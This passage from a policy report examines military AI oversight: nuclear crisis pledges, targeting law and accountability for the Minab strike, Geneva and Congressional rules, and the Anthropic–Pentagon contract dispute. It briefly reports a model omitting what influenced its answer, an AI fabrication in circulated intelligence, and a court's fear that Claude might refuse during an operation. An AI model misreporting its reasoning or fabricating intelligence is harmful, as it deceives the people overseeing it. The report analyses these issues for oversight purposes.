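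It is best to find a dangerous plan years before anyone might use it. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could explore many more such crises and show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. This is probably the safest use of language models in nuclear matters, since analysts would have months to question the results. They would need that time, because the outcomes of the 2026 simulations depended heavily on how researchers set up the game.

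### Pledges and talks

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

The pledges cover only the final decision, so a president who read a false AI warning, chose from three AI-drafted options and gave the order would have kept the promise. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into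 nuclear and related systems.

Traditional arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that countries may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

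According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But the American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account said AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, since they are voluntary and have no means of verification. The understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting in November extends the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

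Experts from both countries have proposed more specific limits. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Melanie Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to ban AI from attacking those systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

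The incident channel still needs a threshold for reporting. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and might need dedicated technical staff. Sisson said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If an AI agent broke into a warning network and set off an alarm, a message that took half an hour to pass through technical staff would arrive too late to inform the decision about how to respond.

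## Who is responsible, and what law and policy require

An officer who approves a target that software recommended has the same legal duties as one who found it on a paper map. Most of those duties appear in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments regard its core rules on precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

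Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and drop the plan if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. If it later becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

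The other duties depend on verification, because an attacker who mistakes a school for a naval facility will also underestimate civilian deaths. Under Article 52, attackers must presume, when in doubt, that a school is not in military use, but this helps only a reviewer who knows the building is a school.

The duty to cancel an attack continues after approval. If a launcher drives into a street market after an officer has approved a strike on it, somebody has to be watching and able to stop the attack. Software that sends a firing order within seconds leaves less time to stop it, so the software needs an equally quick way to withdraw the order.

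### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace

Britain and several other states declared that they understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. A ship's crew with seven seconds left can verify very little, and the law requires only what is feasible in that time.

The reviewers in Gaza are a harder case because, according to the officers, their superiors created the time pressure. Almost no check was feasible for a reviewer with 20 seconds per file, but a longer one may have been feasible for the superiors who set that pace. Article 57 applies to planners as well as to whoever gives the final approval. On this stricter reading, a commander who orders more strikes than the staff can check properly has to justify the shorter checks, which may be easy when the targets are tanks in the open but much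 harder when they are buildings in a town.

Commanders can reply that surprise saves lives and that a day's delay might let an enemy disperse its missiles. These are legitimate military considerations, but they usually matter less when the target is a fixed building than when it is a loaded launcher.

The treaty sets no minimum number of reviewers, and it leaves unclear whether a force can cite a staff shortage it caused. The best guidance comes from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 2000. It called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. A commander who relies on a database known to be unreliable would struggle to meet that standard, even before the system shows any targets. But the committee was only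 giving advice, and no court has applied it to AI.

### Where decision support slips between the rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A missile may therefore need a review under the directive even if the software that recommended its target does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the software's exclusion to a flawed assumption that it leaves human judgment intact.

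Article 36 of Additional Protocol I leaves a similar gap. It requires states to check whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law, but states disagree on whether this covers advisory software. On a narrow view, a program that ranks targets injures nobody and is no more a weapon than a map. On a broader view, software that determines which targets a force considers and how quickly it strikes them is part of its method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to adopt the broader view and make legal reviews mandatory.

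The broader view fits what the software does, but a review would catch only some of the problems. Lawyers would ask whether Maven has any lawful use, which it plainly does, but they would be unlikely to find one stale record among thousands. A review also becomes outdated when developers retrain a model or add another, as they did when they gave Maven a language model. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, although the lawful use of any new means of warfare depends on testing.

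### From the designer to the state

Several people and organisations each control a different part of a strike. The last column of the table uses the reported facts of the Minab school strike as a test.

| Who | What they control | How others can hold them to account | At Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What the software checks and shows | Contract terms and, in theory, lawsuits | Depends on what Palantir promised and what it told users |
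| Data owner | Whether records are current | Mostly internal discipline | Strong case, since the entry was wrong for years |
| Analyst | Whether the evidence supports the label | Discipline, or prosecution for knowing wrongdoing | One analyst noticed the change and recorded it |
| Approving officer | Whether to approve, refuse or ask for more | Own duties under the law of targeting | Depends on what the file showed and the time available |
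| Commander | Pace, staffing and review rules | Own duties as a planner; liability for some crimes by subordinates | Strong case if the commander knew that checks were inadequate |
| State | All of the above | Must make reparation for violations by its forces | Strongest case, because nobody has to identify one guilty person |

Lawsuits against designers rarely succeed in the United States. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because federal law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996, the government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting liability. No court decided whether a better display would have saved the passengers.

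The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer match for Minab. The committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. The only known punishments were at that agency, the CIA, which dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

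A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but this doctrine applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. If every subordinate at Minab honestly believed that the building was a naval facility, there may have been no crime. The commander's own decisions about pace and checking would then matter more, because Article 57 applies directly to those decisions.

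In September the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab. Hindustan Times reports that the finding also covers a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but courts could eventually use its evidence.

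Whether the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack is open to dispute. An attack is usually considered indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a specific military objective or if the attacker cannot limit its effects, but this missile hit the building the military had chosen. Failing to check the building could breach Article 57, though a war crime normally also requires a guilty state of mind, and courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. A prosecutor would probably have to show that somebody knew the record might be out of date and went ahead anyway.

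The United States has not accepted the mission's conclusion and usually takes a narrower position. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. If the Pentagon applies the same test to Minab, an honest mistake would lead to discipline at most.

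Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Investigators would then know whom to ask. But that person could become a scapegoat for errors in a database they couldn't correct and for a timetable they didn't set. The proposal would be fairer if that person could also delay the strike, and if separate people were accountable for the data and the pace. The confusion at Minab over who should check for outdated records suggests that no such arrangement existed there.

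### The talks in Geneva

International rules made specifically for military AI are weak. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. But it is not legally binding and provides for no inspectors. It also sets no limit on how many targets one reviewer may handle, so a state could train its reviewers well and still give them only 20 seconds per target.

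The main treaty talks are about autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The dispute in Geneva is over adding specific prohibitions to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on mines and blinding lasers.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Earlier talks had produced consensus on what the instrument might contain, but not on its legal status. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations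 the month before.

About 100 countries at the UN conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

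Russia and Israel have long argued that existing law is adequate. China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. The definition it proposed in 2018 required that the weapon be impossible to stop once started, which would exclude most systems an army might want to use. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for AI that people can trace and govern, and for someone to be accountable for it. They apply to decision support such as the version of Maven that NATO bought, but they are political commitments that no court can enforce.

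Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a target list that an officer approves in 20 seconds. The General Assembly has a separate track on military AI in general, with informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Decision support fits better there, but so far that track has produced discussion but no rules.

### What Congress may require

The proposals in Congress come closer to covering decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson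 Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change." The extension would close much of the gap in the directive, although the Pentagon would still write the detailed rules.

The Senate committee's version, finished in June, is more detailed. It would require the systems it covers to have a way for people to intervene, fail-safes that return control to a person, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon's independent test office would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association reports that the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which might leave it with far fewer people to do much more work.

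Much of the Senate text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) says the bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Such a threshold is hard to put into practice because reliability varies so much with the setting. It would have to apply to a specific task and conditions, and the Pentagon would have to restore oversight if performance fell.

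Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced on 17 March 2026, focuses on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch. Her office says it would ensure that people authorise when and how autonomous lethal weapons fire. The defence secretary could waive the restriction in writing but could not delegate that power, according to congress.wiki's summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to go into the Senate's base text (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The committee adopted limits on the same subjects, but mostly in Coons and Reed's wording. Her bill has not become law, and its rule on lethal force would do little to stop an officer from approving bad recommendations too quickly.

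Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, described in Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), would add a clear chain of human accountability for AI on the battlefield. None of these proposals has force until Congress agrees on a final text, and the two chambers were still negotiating in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not currently clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

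Congress has also begun to ask questions. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio. The commission can publicise a problem but cannot pass legislation. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators wrote a letter asking for the inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to records on Minab and on another reported case. In the second case, US forces called off an interception after a special operations command in the Pacific had circulated intelligence that may have included an AI fabrication. The material the senators released does not independently confirm either report, which is a good reason for an investigation.

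### Limits set by the supplier

While Congress debated, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract on how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company argued current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defence Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

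Courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two to one. The rulings can coexist because the majority read the second law as not requiring a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it did (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*).

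The court's majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority relied on evidence that the model had declined to answer some researchers' questions, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

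Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In October, seventeen former national security officials filed in support, arguing that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it would probably grant a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

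Both sides have a reasonable concern. The developer may know better than the buyer where a model fails, while a military planner cannot have a company deciding during an operation which orders its product will follow. Agreeing on clear limits before delivery and promising not to change the model without the buyer's consent would help with both problems. But supplier limits are a weak substitute for law. The Pentagon can turn to other suppliers, and by May it had agreements with eight other technology companies for use on classified systems. Anthropic's two exceptions also did not cover ranking targets for an officer to approve, which Claude reportedly did in Maven during the Iran war.

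### What each safeguard would catch

Proposals for closing these gaps address different failures. The military objection to all of them is that they slow decisions, but the delays come at different times.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Use in conditions nobody has tested | Wrong data; changes made after the test | Weeks before fielding or updating |
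| Incident reporting | Repeating a mistake that another unit has already made | A first mistake, or one nobody recognises | Staff time afterwards |
| Minimum review standards | Approval after too little checking | Errors shared by every source checked | Minutes for each target |
| Audit logs | Nobody can establish who saw what | The mistake itself, if people read the log only afterwards | Almost none if automatic |
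| Staffed civilian-protection offices | Ignorance of who uses a building or lives nearby | Targets the specialists never see | Little if they prepare early; more under a deadline |

Certification lags furthest behind software that changes often. If a test takes six weeks and developers release a version every two weeks, three newer versions will be out by the time the first one passes. Testers could recheck only the parts that changed, though a small change to a model can affect its behaviour in unexpected places. A commander could also keep using the older version, which may be slower or less accurate but has known weaknesses. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves.

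The Senate text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Whether it records an event like Minab could depend on how the Pentagon defines these terms. A narrow definition of "system failure" might exclude cases where the software worked as designed but people expected it to do more. Fear of punishment could also deter people from reporting. Civil aviation has a confidential reporting system partly for this reason, and a military version would need to separate honest reports of near misses from investigations of deaths.

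Logs mostly help after a strike, when investigators need to know which files a reviewer opened and for how long. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning, but a model can leave out what influenced its answer, as GPT-3.5 did in Tao's experiment. Records of clicks, sources and software versions would be better evidence. A headquarters that read its logs during a campaign could also notice review times falling and slow down before anyone made a fatal mistake.

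Civilian-protection specialists address the problem closest to the one at Minab. They can do much of their work in peacetime, which weakens the objection about speed. Congress wrote the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in 2022, but that did not prevent Hegseth's staff cuts. A law would also need to cover staffing or require specialists to review certain kinds of target.

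The objection about speed is strongest against minimum review standards, which slow every decision they cover. A fixed number of minutes would also be a poor standard, because a reviewer could spend them looking at the same wrong record. A better standard would require specific evidence for every fixed building, such as a recent image and one source from outside the target database. A commander could waive the requirement in writing for a target about to fire. The log would then show how often commanders used the waiver, and whether they used it for launchers or for buildings they had time to review.
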